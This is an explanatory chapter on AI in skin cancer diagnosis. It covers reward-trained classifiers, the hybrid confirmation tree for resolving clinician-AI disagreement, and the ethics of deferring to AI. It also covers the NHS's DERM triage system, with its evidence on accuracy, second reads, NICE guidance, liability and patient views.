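Developers can also train a model to account for some mistakes being more harmful than others. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, started with a CNN that chose between seven diagnoses and had been trained without considering how dangerous each mistake was. Three dermatologists then agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis. A second network took the CNN's probabilities and image features and learned, by trial and error, to predict the reward for each diagnosis. It selects the diagnosis with the highest expected reward.

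Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, calling a nevus a melanoma costs 1 point, and calling a melanoma a nevus costs 5. These numbers are invented. For a lesion with a 30% chance of being melanoma and a 70% chance of being a nevus:

Expected reward for "nevus" = (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 5) = −0.8

Expected reward for "melanoma" = (0.3 × 1) − (0.7 × 1) = −0.4

The better answer is "melanoma", although a nevus is more than twice as likely. With these points, "melanoma" is the better answer once its probability passes 25%, so the reward table is equivalent to a threshold probability.

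A clinician needs to know whether a tool's diagnosis reflects only probabilities or also the harm a wrong answer would do. If it includes harm, a dermatologist who says "nevus" when the model says "melanoma" may agree with the model about the probabilities and differ only for that reason. The dermatologist should then read "melanoma" as "too risky to call a nevus". Reading it as "probably melanoma" and also applying a low threshold for biopsy would count the same caution twice.

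On 1,511 test images, the reward-trained model made more mistakes than the original CNN, 333 instead of 298, but fewer of the most dangerous kind, which is missing a melanoma. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 79.5%, up from 61.4% for the CNN, mainly because it recognized melanomas that the CNN had called nevi.

Barata and colleagues then asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images online and choose whether to dismiss, monitor, locally treat or excise each lesion. The dermatologists answered first without AI and then with the probabilities from one of the two models.

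| | No AI | Original CNN | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas correctly named | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best plan chosen, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best plan chosen, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

Without AI, the dermatologists chose to excise more melanomas than they correctly diagnosed, as in the German hospitals. With AI, their plans improved less than their diagnoses, partly because only "dismiss" counted as the best plan for a nevus. A dermatologist who sensibly chose to monitor an odd-looking nevus got no credit.

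Applying thresholds to a model's output sometimes accounted for the harms of different errors better than retraining the model. Barata and colleagues also left the original CNN unchanged and applied experts' threshold probabilities to its output. When the only choice was to excise or dismiss, this worked about as well as the reward-trained model. When local treatment was also an option, using the thresholds led to mismanagement of 5.2% of malignant and precancerous lesions, compared with 13.4% for the reward-trained model and 21.8% when management followed the most likely diagnosis. A clinic can also change a threshold without retraining the model.

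The reward-based approach worked better for high-risk patients with many moles, for whom monitoring is a realistic alternative to biopsy. The team simulated decisions on 7,375 lesions, including 55 very early melanomas, from 524 patients, and trained a version of the model to consider all of a patient's lesions together.

| Approach | Melanomas removed | Patients losing more than three benign lesions |
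|---|---|---|
| Act on the most likely diagnosis | 5 of 55 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 of 55 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 of 55 | 98 |
| Reward-trained model | 34 of 55 | 23 |

The reward-trained model would have monitored another 11 melanomas and still dismissed 10. The experts considered monitoring acceptable because melanomas found this way usually grow slowly. But the model would also have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, about six per patient, each needing another set of photographs and another appointment.

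The rewards and thresholds came only from doctors, and Barata and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients could draw up the tables together. Patients may prefer to be cautious. Healio's *Patients may be receptive to skin cancer screening via artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that 67% of the patients interviewed said a biopsy was the best way to resolve a conflict between a human and an AI. That rule is easy to accept for one doubtful mole, but a patient with 50 moles could end up with a lot of scars if the model flags many harmless ones.

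## Asking a second clinician to settle the disagreement

A dermatologist who disagrees with a model can also ask a colleague, which, unlike a biopsy, leaves no scar. Suppose the dermatologist diagnoses the man's brown patch as a seborrhoeic keratosis, while the model separately classifies it as a melanoma. A colleague receives the photographs and the history, but isn't told either answer, and makes the final diagnosis.

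Berger and colleagues call this procedure the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A clinician and an AI each judge the lesion without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second clinician who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

Nobody receives advice from the AI, so nobody has to judge whether to believe it. At least one clinician also supports every final answer.

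### The expected accuracy

The basic formula assumes that there are two possible answers, that both clinicians are equally accurate, and that the errors of all three are unrelated. If p is the accuracy of each clinician and a is the accuracy of the AI, then:

Accuracy = (p × a) + (p × (1 − a) × p) + ((1 − p) × a × p)

The three terms cover the cases in which the first clinician and the AI are both right, only the two clinicians are right, and only the AI and the second clinician are right. For clinicians who are right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 82% of the time, as in Maron's study:

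Accuracy = 53.3% + 7.6% + 18.7% = 79.6%

The first clinician and the AI would disagree on 40.4% of lesions, and these would need a second read. The table compares this approach with other ways of using the same clinicians and AI.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Clinicians needed per lesion |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician alone | 65% | 1 |
| Majority of three clinicians | 72% | 2.5 |
| One clinician with AI advice, switching as Maron's dermatologists did | 74% | 1 |
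| Hybrid confirmation tree | 80% | 1.4 |
| AI alone | 82% | 0 |

The AI alone is still the most accurate. It is right in about seven of every ten disagreements, so the tree can beat it only if the second clinician is right more often than that on the disputed lesions. A senior colleague who was right on 80% of them would raise the tree's accuracy to about 86%. The tree also does well when the clinicians and the AI are equally accurate. If each were right 80% of the time, the tree would be right 90% of the time.

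These figures are optimistic because two dermatologists often make the same mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that allows for this. Suppose the second clinician in effect copies the first one's answer on 30% of lesions and judges the rest independently. In the 65% and 82% example, the tree's accuracy then falls from 80% to 75%, which is barely better than ordinary advice.

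### The comparison with AI advice

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree on real judgements from ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Two datasets were on skin cancer, and the others covered colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the investigators paired people who had judged it without AI, used one as the first reader and the other as the tie-breaker, and counted how often the tree gave the right answer. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

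The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.3. For the clinicians in Chanda's 2024 experiment, the gain was 3.3 points over predictions alone and about the same over predictions with explanations. In the other skin dataset, from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, 20 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy each of 24 lesions. The gain was 4.7 points, but it could be due to chance.

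The tree had higher sensitivity than advised people in every dataset, but higher specificity in only half of them.

The comparison slightly favours tie-breaking, because that procedure can call on two people, while advice is given to only one. Also, no one in these datasets served as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that the lesion was in dispute, and might examine it more carefully or be quicker to call it malignant. With only two possible answers, a tie-breaker who sees the first clinician's diagnosis can also work out the AI's, so a service would have to hide both.

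Nobody seems to have tested the tree on dermatology patients. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah describes a randomised study of AI on a teledermatoscopy platform. The study, which started in 2023 and aimed to recruit 30 participants, examines how clinicians rely on the AI's advice and does not include a tie-breaker.

### Why a second person did better

When the AI was right and the person had first disagreed with it, advised people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. Advised people who had already made the right diagnosis only had to keep it, whereas tie-breakers had to work it out from scratch, often on a difficult case.

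The tree came out ahead because the AI was right in most disagreements. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. The number of these that each procedure got right was:

Advice: (21 × 0.34) + (13 × 0.80) = 17.5

Tree: (21 × 0.71) + (13 × 0.47) = 21.0

The difference of 3.5 points is a little smaller than the measured gain of 4.45 because the rates are rounded averages from very different tasks.

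Tie-breakers were hardly better than advised people at separating right AI answers from wrong ones. Their rates give a d′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for advised people. The main difference was that tie-breakers sided with the AI far more often. Advised people could therefore have gained much of the same accuracy by accepting more advice, without a second reader. Berger and colleagues make this point about their dataset on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%.

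When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people advised by the AI and 17 points less accurate than people without AI. When the AI was right, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than advised people. If these differences held elsewhere, the tree would be less accurate than advised people wherever the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. The AIs in the ten datasets were right 77% of the time overall, but a model could fall below 53% on some types of lesion, such as melanomas without pigment. A service would do better to send those lesions straight to a specialist than to let agreement with the AI settle the diagnosis.

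Advice may also work better with experienced dermatologists than these averages suggest. In *Diagnostic performance of human-artificial intelligence (AI) collaboration in teledermoscopy*, Nätterdahl, Krakowski and colleagues tested an AI on 1,597 referrals with 21 assessors, two-thirds of whom had more than eight years' experience. When the assessors disagreed with the AI, they corrected 41% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned 15% of their right ones. Tie-breakers with the average rates from the ten datasets would outperform advice at these rates only if the AI was right at least 1.3 times as often as the dermatologist when the two disagreed.

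### Cost, delay and the choice of tie-breaker

The tree would have needed a second read for 33% of the lesions in Chanda's data and 35% in Vodrahalli's. In Chanda's data, each additional correct diagnosis would have required about ten of these reads. Berger and colleagues count only the number of readers, not their time or pay. The patient may not notice the delay if the second clinician can work from photographs, but may need another appointment if that clinician has to feel the lesion.

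Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with a majority vote of three dermatologists. They used 100 dermoscopic images, which 157 dermatologists had classified as melanoma or benign, and 100 ordinary photographs, which 145 had classified. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than the vote on the dermoscopic images and 8.5 points more accurate on the photographs. Across these two sets and four non-medical ones, it needed between 28% and 44% fewer human judgements than the vote, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

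The choice of tie-breaker matters a lot. In five of the datasets used for the comparison with advice, including both on skin cancer, the same people judged cases with and without AI. Berger and colleagues divided these people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained or lost compared with giving the first reader AI advice.

| First reader | Tie-breaker from the weakest third | Tie-breaker from the middle third | Tie-breaker from the strongest third |
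|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle third | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strongest third | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

When the tie-breaker was weak, the tree did worse than advice for every kind of first reader. Scarce experts are therefore best used to settle cases where a less experienced colleague and the AI disagree. A clinic that sent these cases to whoever was free could lose the benefit.

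Chanda's data seem to contradict part of this pattern. The strongest third of first readers gained 8.4 points from the tree, and the weakest third gained nothing. Luck probably explains some of the difference, because the investigators ranked each clinician and ran the tree using the same 15 or so answers, while the answers with AI advice came from a later round.

A second opinion also has to compete with a biopsy, which usually gives a more reliable answer. In Heinlein's study, 40% of the lesions that only ADAE had called melanoma were melanomas. Suppose a colleague who recognises 80% of melanomas and clears 80% of other lesions looks at one of these and calls it benign:

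Odds of melanoma = 40/60 × 20/80 = 1/6

When a second clinician also judges the lesion benign, the risk of melanoma is still about 14%, or higher if the two clinicians tend to make the same mistakes. A dermatologist who removes lesions above a 5% risk should still remove this one. A colleague's opinion is more useful when the risk is close to the threshold, or when a patient has so many flagged moles that removing them all would be unreasonable.

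A clinic can adjust the tree for the greater harm of a missed melanoma by lowering the score at which the AI flags a lesion. At the lowest threshold, the AI flags every lesion, and a lesion is removed unless both clinicians call it benign. At the highest, the AI flags nothing, and a lesion is removed only if both call it malignant. Berger and colleagues show that thresholds in between give a range of trade-offs between missed cancers and false alarms, which a simple vote among doctors can't offer. A low threshold would also cost more, because it would send more of the first clinician's benign diagnoses to a colleague.

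### Should agreement settle the matter?

Ethicists had proposed a similar procedure before these simulations, more out of concern for responsibility than for accuracy. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that two doctors who disagree can explain their reasons and challenge each other's. An AI cannot do this, even if it is more accurate than the doctor. The doctor may be unable to explain the AI's diagnosis to the patient after accepting it, or to show where it went wrong after rejecting it. The AI also cannot take responsibility for a mistake.

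They compare the AI to a trusted colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the doctor in charge could not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was. Their "rule of disagreement" therefore requires another doctor's opinion whenever an AI contradicts the doctor in charge. If the AI agrees, the doctor can proceed.

Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule sacrifices some of the AI's speed and doesn't help places without doctors. In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they also warn that doctors might look at the AI's answer first and then construct a diagnosis to fit it. One remedy they suggest is a system that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

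Kempt and Nagel's rule differs from the tree in what the second doctor does. They value the exchange of reasons between doctors, but a colleague who has heard the first doctor's reasons is no longer independent. A clinic could get both an independent opinion and a discussion by asking the colleague to record a diagnosis before the two doctors discuss the case.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. A doctor and an AI may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a doctor has to explain why the AI's answer counts as confirmation. They argue that if disagreement requires another doctor's opinion, so does agreement, and the AI no longer saves any time. They see this as a considerable reason to reject the rule. They would rather make AI easier to interpret and train doctors to watch for declines in its accuracy.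 However, they worry less about AI being hard to interpret in visual skin cancer diagnosis than elsewhere.

Maron's figures support Jongsma and Sand's premise but not their conclusion. When the dermatologists and the CNN agreed, they were both wrong about one time in eight, and the tree would leave all those errors uncorrected. But with only two possible diagnoses, one side must be wrong in every disagreement, so a clinic with limited time for second reads is right to start there. It could then add cases that both sides called benign but where the AI's confidence was low, since low confidence was a warning sign in Maron's study.

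Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that asking a second doctor can delay treatment and may produce a third answer. Their example is a blood clot in the lung, which has to be treated promptly. A short delay matters less for most skin lesions, but a third answer is still possible. If the first dermatologist diagnoses a keratosis, the AI a melanoma and the colleague a basal cell carcinoma, there is no majority. Asking the colleague whether to biopsy the lesion, instead of what it is, avoids this problem.

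Grote and Berens argue for deferring to the AI when it disagrees with a dermatologist and both are similarly confident, because the AI has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. The AI's higher accuracy in the six datasets gives their argument some support. But Pozzi and colleagues object that accuracy alone does not make an AI an expert, because a doctor may have information about the patient that the AI lacks.

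In their view, a disagreement can also lead to a plan that neither side first proposed, so doctors don't always have to decide who is right. For a mole that looks slightly atypical, that plan might be to monitor it. Monitoring would be a poor compromise for the brown patch, which has already grown and might be a melanoma.

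## Running a referral service in which AI sorts patients

In a triage service, the AI's output can decide whether a dermatologist looks at a lesion at all. DERM, the system that NHS trusts in England use, assesses lesions that GPs have referred as possible cancers, so every "benign" label conflicts with a GP's suspicion. If the service then discharges the patient automatically, no clinician reconsiders the case.

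When the AI labels a lesion benign, it is usually right, because GPs refer cautiously. Only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). The danger is that the AI will also label some of those cancers benign, and those patients will be discharged.

### From referral to result

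A patient passes through the DERM pathway in five steps:

1. The GP makes an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer. The patient should then learn within 28 days whether it is cancer.
2. A nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer takes pictures of the lesion, using a smartphone with a dermoscopic lens attached. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends asking for the patient's informed consent before DERM analyses them.
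3. DERM gives the lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intra-epidermal carcinoma (an early squamous cell carcinoma confined to the epidermis), actinic keratosis, atypical nevus or benign.
4. If the label is "benign", the service discharges the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. A trust can have a clinician check these cases first, which the NHS calls a second read, or it can let DERM's label stand alone.
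5. If the label is a cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do.

Many patients never reach step 3. The hospital in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* did not use DERM for anyone under 18 or with four or more lesions. It also excluded lesions that were ulcerated, previously biopsied, wider than 2.3 cm, or obscured by hair, a tattoo or a scar, and those on the genitals, mucous membranes, palms or soles. DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics, told NICE that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. A dermatologist has to assess these lesions from photographs or in person. The man with the brown patch on his back would be eligible if the patch was no wider than 2.3 cm.

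### The first 1,230 lesions at one hospital

Charles Earnshaw, Karmen Cheung and colleagues published that study in June 2026. They followed every lesion that DERM assessed in its first three months at a specialist department in north-west England, starting in November 2024. The department did not let DERM discharge any patient on its own.

| What happened after DERM | Lesions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
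| Straight to a dermatologist in person | 711 | 318 biopsied |
| Remote check by a dermatologist because DERM could not use the image | 208 | Some discharged, others seen in person |
| Remote check by a dermatologist of a discharge that DERM proposed | 311 | 231 discharged, 80 seen in person, of whom 35 had a biopsy |

274 lesions (22%) did not need an in-person appointment. Earnshaw and colleagues credit the AI with avoiding these appointments, but 43 of the lesions apparently had images that DERM could not use, so the dermatologists who checked those images deserve the credit for those 43.

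Histopathology was available for 353 lesions. DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists who saw the patients. Its specificity was 21%, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. These percentages imply the following counts.

| | Cancers (148) | Other lesions (205) |
|---|---|---|
| DERM's label was a cancer | 141 | 162 |
| Dermatologist's first diagnosis was a cancer | 131 | 80 |

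DERM identified ten more cancers than the dermatologists did, but it also raised 82 more false alarms. The study counted only the dermatologists' first diagnosis on the biopsy request. That diagnosis was wrong for 17 patients with cancer, but all 17 had a biopsy rather than being sent home.

Restricting the sample to biopsied lesions distorts both sets of figures. It leaves out any cancer that a dermatologist wrongly decided not to biopsy, which makes the dermatologists look more accurate than they were. It also leaves out the 231 lesions that nobody biopsied, most of which DERM had presumably labelled correctly, so the 21% specificity is too low for the whole service. If all 231 were benign, DERM cleared at least 319 of 874 benign lesions, or 36%. That is closer to the 42% that Skin Analytics assumed, based on its own real-world data, in the economic model it gave to NICE.

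Nor was it a contest between independent judges, because the dermatologists could see DERM's label before they made a diagnosis.

A cancer label added very little information for a dermatologist in the clinic. Of the 353 biopsied lesions, 42% were cancers, compared with 46.5% of those with a cancer label. The difference was small because DERM had given 303 of the 353 a cancer label. Across all the lesions that DERM could assess, a cancer label raised the risk from about 14% to at least 20%, on the same assumption that unbiopsied lesions were benign. That increase is why the patient has an appointment, so a dermatologist who already treats everyone in the clinic as a higher-risk patient should not raise their estimate of the risk again because of the label.

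### Reading "melanoma" as "not excluded"

In the 318 biopsied cases that had gone straight to an appointment, DERM named the exact diagnosis in 28.6%, the dermatologists in 61.6% and the GPs in 22.5%. When any diagnosis of the right general type counted as correct, such as "melanoma" for a benign nevus, DERM was right in 52% of cases and the dermatologists in 75%.

DERM's low score is partly due to its design. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM applies what NICE calls a risk hierarchy and gives it the more severe label. In an invented example, a system calculates an 80% chance of a nevus, 12% of basal cell carcinoma and 8% of melanoma. If it has to report the most severe type with a chance of 5% or more, it will report melanoma, even though that is the least likely of the three.

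The label "melanoma" means only that melanoma has not been excluded, but labels lower in the hierarchy are more informative. If melanoma is at the top, "basal cell carcinoma" also means that the system found too little sign of melanoma to report it, and "benign" means that it found too little sign of anything worse. The same label can mean different things in different hospitals, because each trust can choose how cautiously to set DERM.

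To reduce automation bias, Earnshaw and colleagues propose that DERM show only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". This would make better use of what DERM does well, but whoever books the appointments could not distinguish a melanoma from a less urgent basal cell carcinoma from the label alone. "Malignant" is also too strong, because more than half of the biopsied lesions with a cancer label were not cancer. "Cancer not excluded", with the most serious possibility named beside it, would be more accurate. Neither version has been tested yet.

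### What the second read found

The 311 discharges DERM proposed are the study's best evidence on whether it could safely work alone. The dermatologists who checked the images overruled 80 (26%). Four of those 80 lesions were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

Without the second read, the service would have sent those four patients home. They made up 1.3% of the proposed discharges, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. The study doesn't report follow-up of the 231 patients who went home, so it can't show whether the dermatologists and DERM both missed other cancers.

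Finding the four cancers took 311 remote reads, 80 appointments and 35 biopsies, or about 78 reads and 20 appointments per cancer. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a read by its own dermatologists. At that price, the reads alone would cost about £1,300 per cancer. Three of the cancers were of a type that rarely spreads, so a delay might have done those patients little harm, but the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma, which was more worrying.

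Three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, had the label "actinic keratosis". All three patients saw a dermatologist promptly because this department gave appointments to people with that label. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that another trust might treat actinic keratoses as a low priority, and a patient with a mislabelled melanoma could then wait a long time. The safety of a triage system therefore depends on both the accuracy of its labels and what each trust does with each label.

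### The case for letting DERM discharge patients alone

England has too few dermatologists for the number of referrals. According to NHS England, more than 650,000 people entered the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not get an answer within 28 days. People with painful inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis wait longer because urgent referrals come first. A second read by a dermatologist takes up some of the time that DERM is supposed to save.

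DERM also seems to detect cancer about as well as the dermatologists it would replace at this stage. NICE reviewed two studies by Marsden and colleagues that compared dermatologists with DERM working alone.

| Comparison | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With teledermatology | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
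| With face-to-face assessment | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance, and neither study was designed to prove that DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. DERM cleared about as many benign lesions as dermatologists working from photographs but far fewer than those who saw the patient. In the second study, a single dermatologist decided whether unbiopsied lesions were benign, which could have favoured the dermatologists.

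Larger datasets come from services that already use DERM. Skin Analytics gave NICE data on 85,955 lesions. Only 27,747 of them had the final outcomes and recent software version needed to calculate sensitivity, which was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. Digital Health's *AI could speed skin cancer diagnosis, finds NHSE report* describes a separate evaluation of more than 33,000 lesions, which NHS England commissioned from the consultancy Edge Health. According to Stanciuc, the evaluation found that DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person.

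Percentages like these are less impressive than they sound, because most referred lesions are harmless. A service that discharged all patients without examining them would be right 94% of the time. The hypothetical service below receives 1,000 referrals, of which 6% are cancer, matching the national rate, and uses a system with 95% sensitivity and 42% specificity.

| | Cancer | Not cancer | All |
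|---|---|---|---|
| Label is a cancer | 57 | 545 | 602 |
| Label is benign, patient discharged | 3 | 395 | 398 |
| All | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

More than 99% of the discharges are correct, but three people go home with a cancer. NICE's assessors estimated that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would catch roughly two of those three cancers. For each extra cancer found, dermatologists would have to read about 220 sets of images and, if they overruled DERM as often as Earnshaw's dermatologists did, see nearly 60 more patients in person. In an earlier study of two NHS trusts, second readers overruled 40% to 50% of proposed discharges, which would mean about 90 to 110 appointments for each extra cancer found.

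Some of those appointments would otherwise go to patients DERM has flagged, who are more likely to have cancer. If the second read delays diagnosis for these flagged patients, it could do more harm than it prevents.

### The case against

That argument assumes that the time DERM saves goes to patients who are waiting. Stanciuc reports that Skin Analytics estimates the rollout in south-east England will free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments. In an evaluation, NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research collaboration in the same region, forecast a saving of 2,600 dermatologist appointments a year in an average trust.

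*Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used public data from 24 NHS trusts to compare the share of patients with suspected cancer who waited more than 28 days for an answer before and after each trust introduced an AI triage system. Some trusts improved and others got worse, with no consistent improvement overall. A trust therefore can't assume that AI triage will shorten waits. The result doesn't prove that the AI failed to help, because trusts that were already struggling may have been keener to adopt it, and staffing and referral numbers also change over time.

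Sorting patients with AI may not get them diagnosed sooner. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* reports a randomised trial in five NHS trusts, in which AI moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis any sooner, because the later steps took as long as before. Skin cancer patients also need a biopsy and a pathologist's report, and the AI tool DERM does not speed up either step.

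Automatic discharge may also create work elsewhere. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion, and a patient referred urgently who turns out to have an inflammatory disease still needs a diagnosis and treatment. A dermatologist could provide both at the first appointment, but a patient discharged automatically may have to join the routine queue. Clinical experts told NICE that this could cancel out some of the gain in capacity.

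Without a second read, mistakes are also harder to discover, because the service learns of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back and someone connects the new diagnosis with the old label. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to abandon human review entirely.

A trust could have dermatologists read a random sample of discharges. If 1% of discharges were cancers, reading 500 should turn up about five, enough to notice if the rate had risen sharply after a software update. Sampling would protect few individual patients, but it would take much less time than reading every discharge.

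This evidence better supports the claim that DERM misses few cancers than the claim that it shortens waits. A trust with long delays and good monitoring has a reasonable case for automatic discharge. A trust that already gives nearly everyone an answer within 28 days would gain less from dropping the second read, and would still miss the cancers it would have caught.

None of this evidence covers patients who photograph their own lesions, because the studies above relied on trained staff with a dermoscopic lens. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a certified version that assesses lesions autonomously from ordinary smartphone pictures. It needs its own trials, especially since the CNN that Tschandl and colleagues tested did much worse on patients' own photographs than on clinical ones.

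### NICE's changing position

In August 2024, NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 allows trusts to use DERM, either alone or with a second read, for three years while Skin Analytics collects evidence. NICE will then decide whether to recommend it for routine use, and can withdraw the guidance earlier if it does not receive the evidence.

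The guidance requires trusts to monitor DERM's accuracy and a healthcare professional to review every case in which the patient has black or brown skin. NHS England also advises trusts to consider starting with second reads for everyone and moving to autonomous use once they are confident in how the service is running.

NICE last reviewed the guidance on 17 March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, but it changed the evidence Skin Analytics has to provide. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) had classed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology as essential for a future decision. In March, NICE reclassified the comparison as helpful rather than essential, and asked for data on DERM both with and without a second read. Evidence on DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy in darker skin remains essential. It makes sense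 to ask harder questions about workload, given what Carson and colleagues found. Relaxing the demand for a comparison is more debatable, since the existing studies did not establish that DERM and teledermatology are equally sensitive.

The update also defined black or brown skin as Fitzpatrick types V and VI. NICE notes that the research on DERM mainly involved people with types I to III, so for type IV there seems to be little evidence and no compulsory second read. For types V and VI, Skin Analytics reported that DERM had missed no cancers, but the numbers were small. If there had been 20 cancers, for example, a system that misses one in eight on average could still have found them all.

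The plan also calls for a record of cases where DERM and clinicians disagree, ideally with the reasons. NICE suggests that Skin Analytics could track the disagreement rate over time to look for automation bias. Unless the company also compared the disagreements with histopathology, a falling rate would be as ambiguous as it was among the radiologists who came to reject fewer of their AI's findings.

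### Who answers for the decision

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer "without oversight". NICE, however, states that its guidance does not override health professionals' responsibility for decisions about individual patients. That principle can be applied when a dermatologist reads the case, because the dermatologist has made a decision whether they overrule a "melanoma" label and discharge the patient or approve a "benign" label without looking properly.

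When the system discharges a patient automatically, no professional has made a decision about that patient. Responsibility would then seem to lie with the trust, which chose the system, its settings and its checks, and with the manufacturer. The NHS is only just receiving its first AI-related claims, so it is unclear how courts will divide responsibility between the two.

Uncertainty about liability could change what dermatologists do. If a dermatologist overrides a cancer label and is wrong, the record will include the AI's warning. An unnecessary biopsy is much less likely to lead to a claim. Dermatologists who think this way will biopsy more of the lesions DERM flags, even when they are fairly sure the label is only a precaution. Some NHS staff told evaluators they feared DERM's cautious labels would increase biopsies, though others reported fewer biopsies.

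DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* explains that most medical devices containing AI count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The article does not require someone to check every result, so it does not obviously rule out automatic discharge. However, a hospital would need staff who could notice a problem and intervene.

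These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Council of the EU adopted in June 2026, gives manufacturers until August 2028. Device makers had lobbied to be covered only by the existing medical device rules, but both sets of rules will apply, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Act does not govern NHS hospitals in England, but it would apply to DERM in an EU country.

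In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a skin cancer device for primary care on narrower terms. The handheld device, DermaSensor, shines light into a lesion and analyses how the tissue scatters it. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA authorised it for lesions that already look suspicious, in patients aged 40 and over, to help a clinician decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The clinician therefore still decides, and can refer a patient despite a reassuring result.

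DermaSensor's sensitivity for melanoma was 95.5%, but its specificity was only 20.7% to 32.5%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*. In a study led by the dermatologist Rebecca Hartman, 16% of the device's positive results were correct. Hartman asked whether such a device could send dermatologists more patients. That would be more likely if primary care doctors were afraid to override a positive result.

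### What patients accept

Patients' answers depend on which alternative they have in mind. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a UK study in which more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs chose between imaginary AI tools that differed in accuracy, cost, place of use and the range of skin tones in the development data. Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs cared about this even more than patients did. People also preferred a tool used by a professional in a GP surgery to one they would use alone at home.

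Despite that preference, they might still accept automatic discharge from a hospital pathway, where a GP has examined them and a trained person takes the photographs. NICE reviewed interviews with 21 people who had been offered DERM at four NHS sites. They were highly satisfied with the service, mainly because it was quick, but some said a professional's review was important to them. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and were uneasy about using AI without review so early.

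A Skin Analytics representative said in Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI than wait* that patients care most about how fast they are assessed, and that they are comfortable choosing AI if it is faster. The company has an interest in saying this, but it is compatible with the Bristol findings. People can put accuracy first when choosing between two tools, yet may take the earliest result on offer after three weeks of worrying about a mole.

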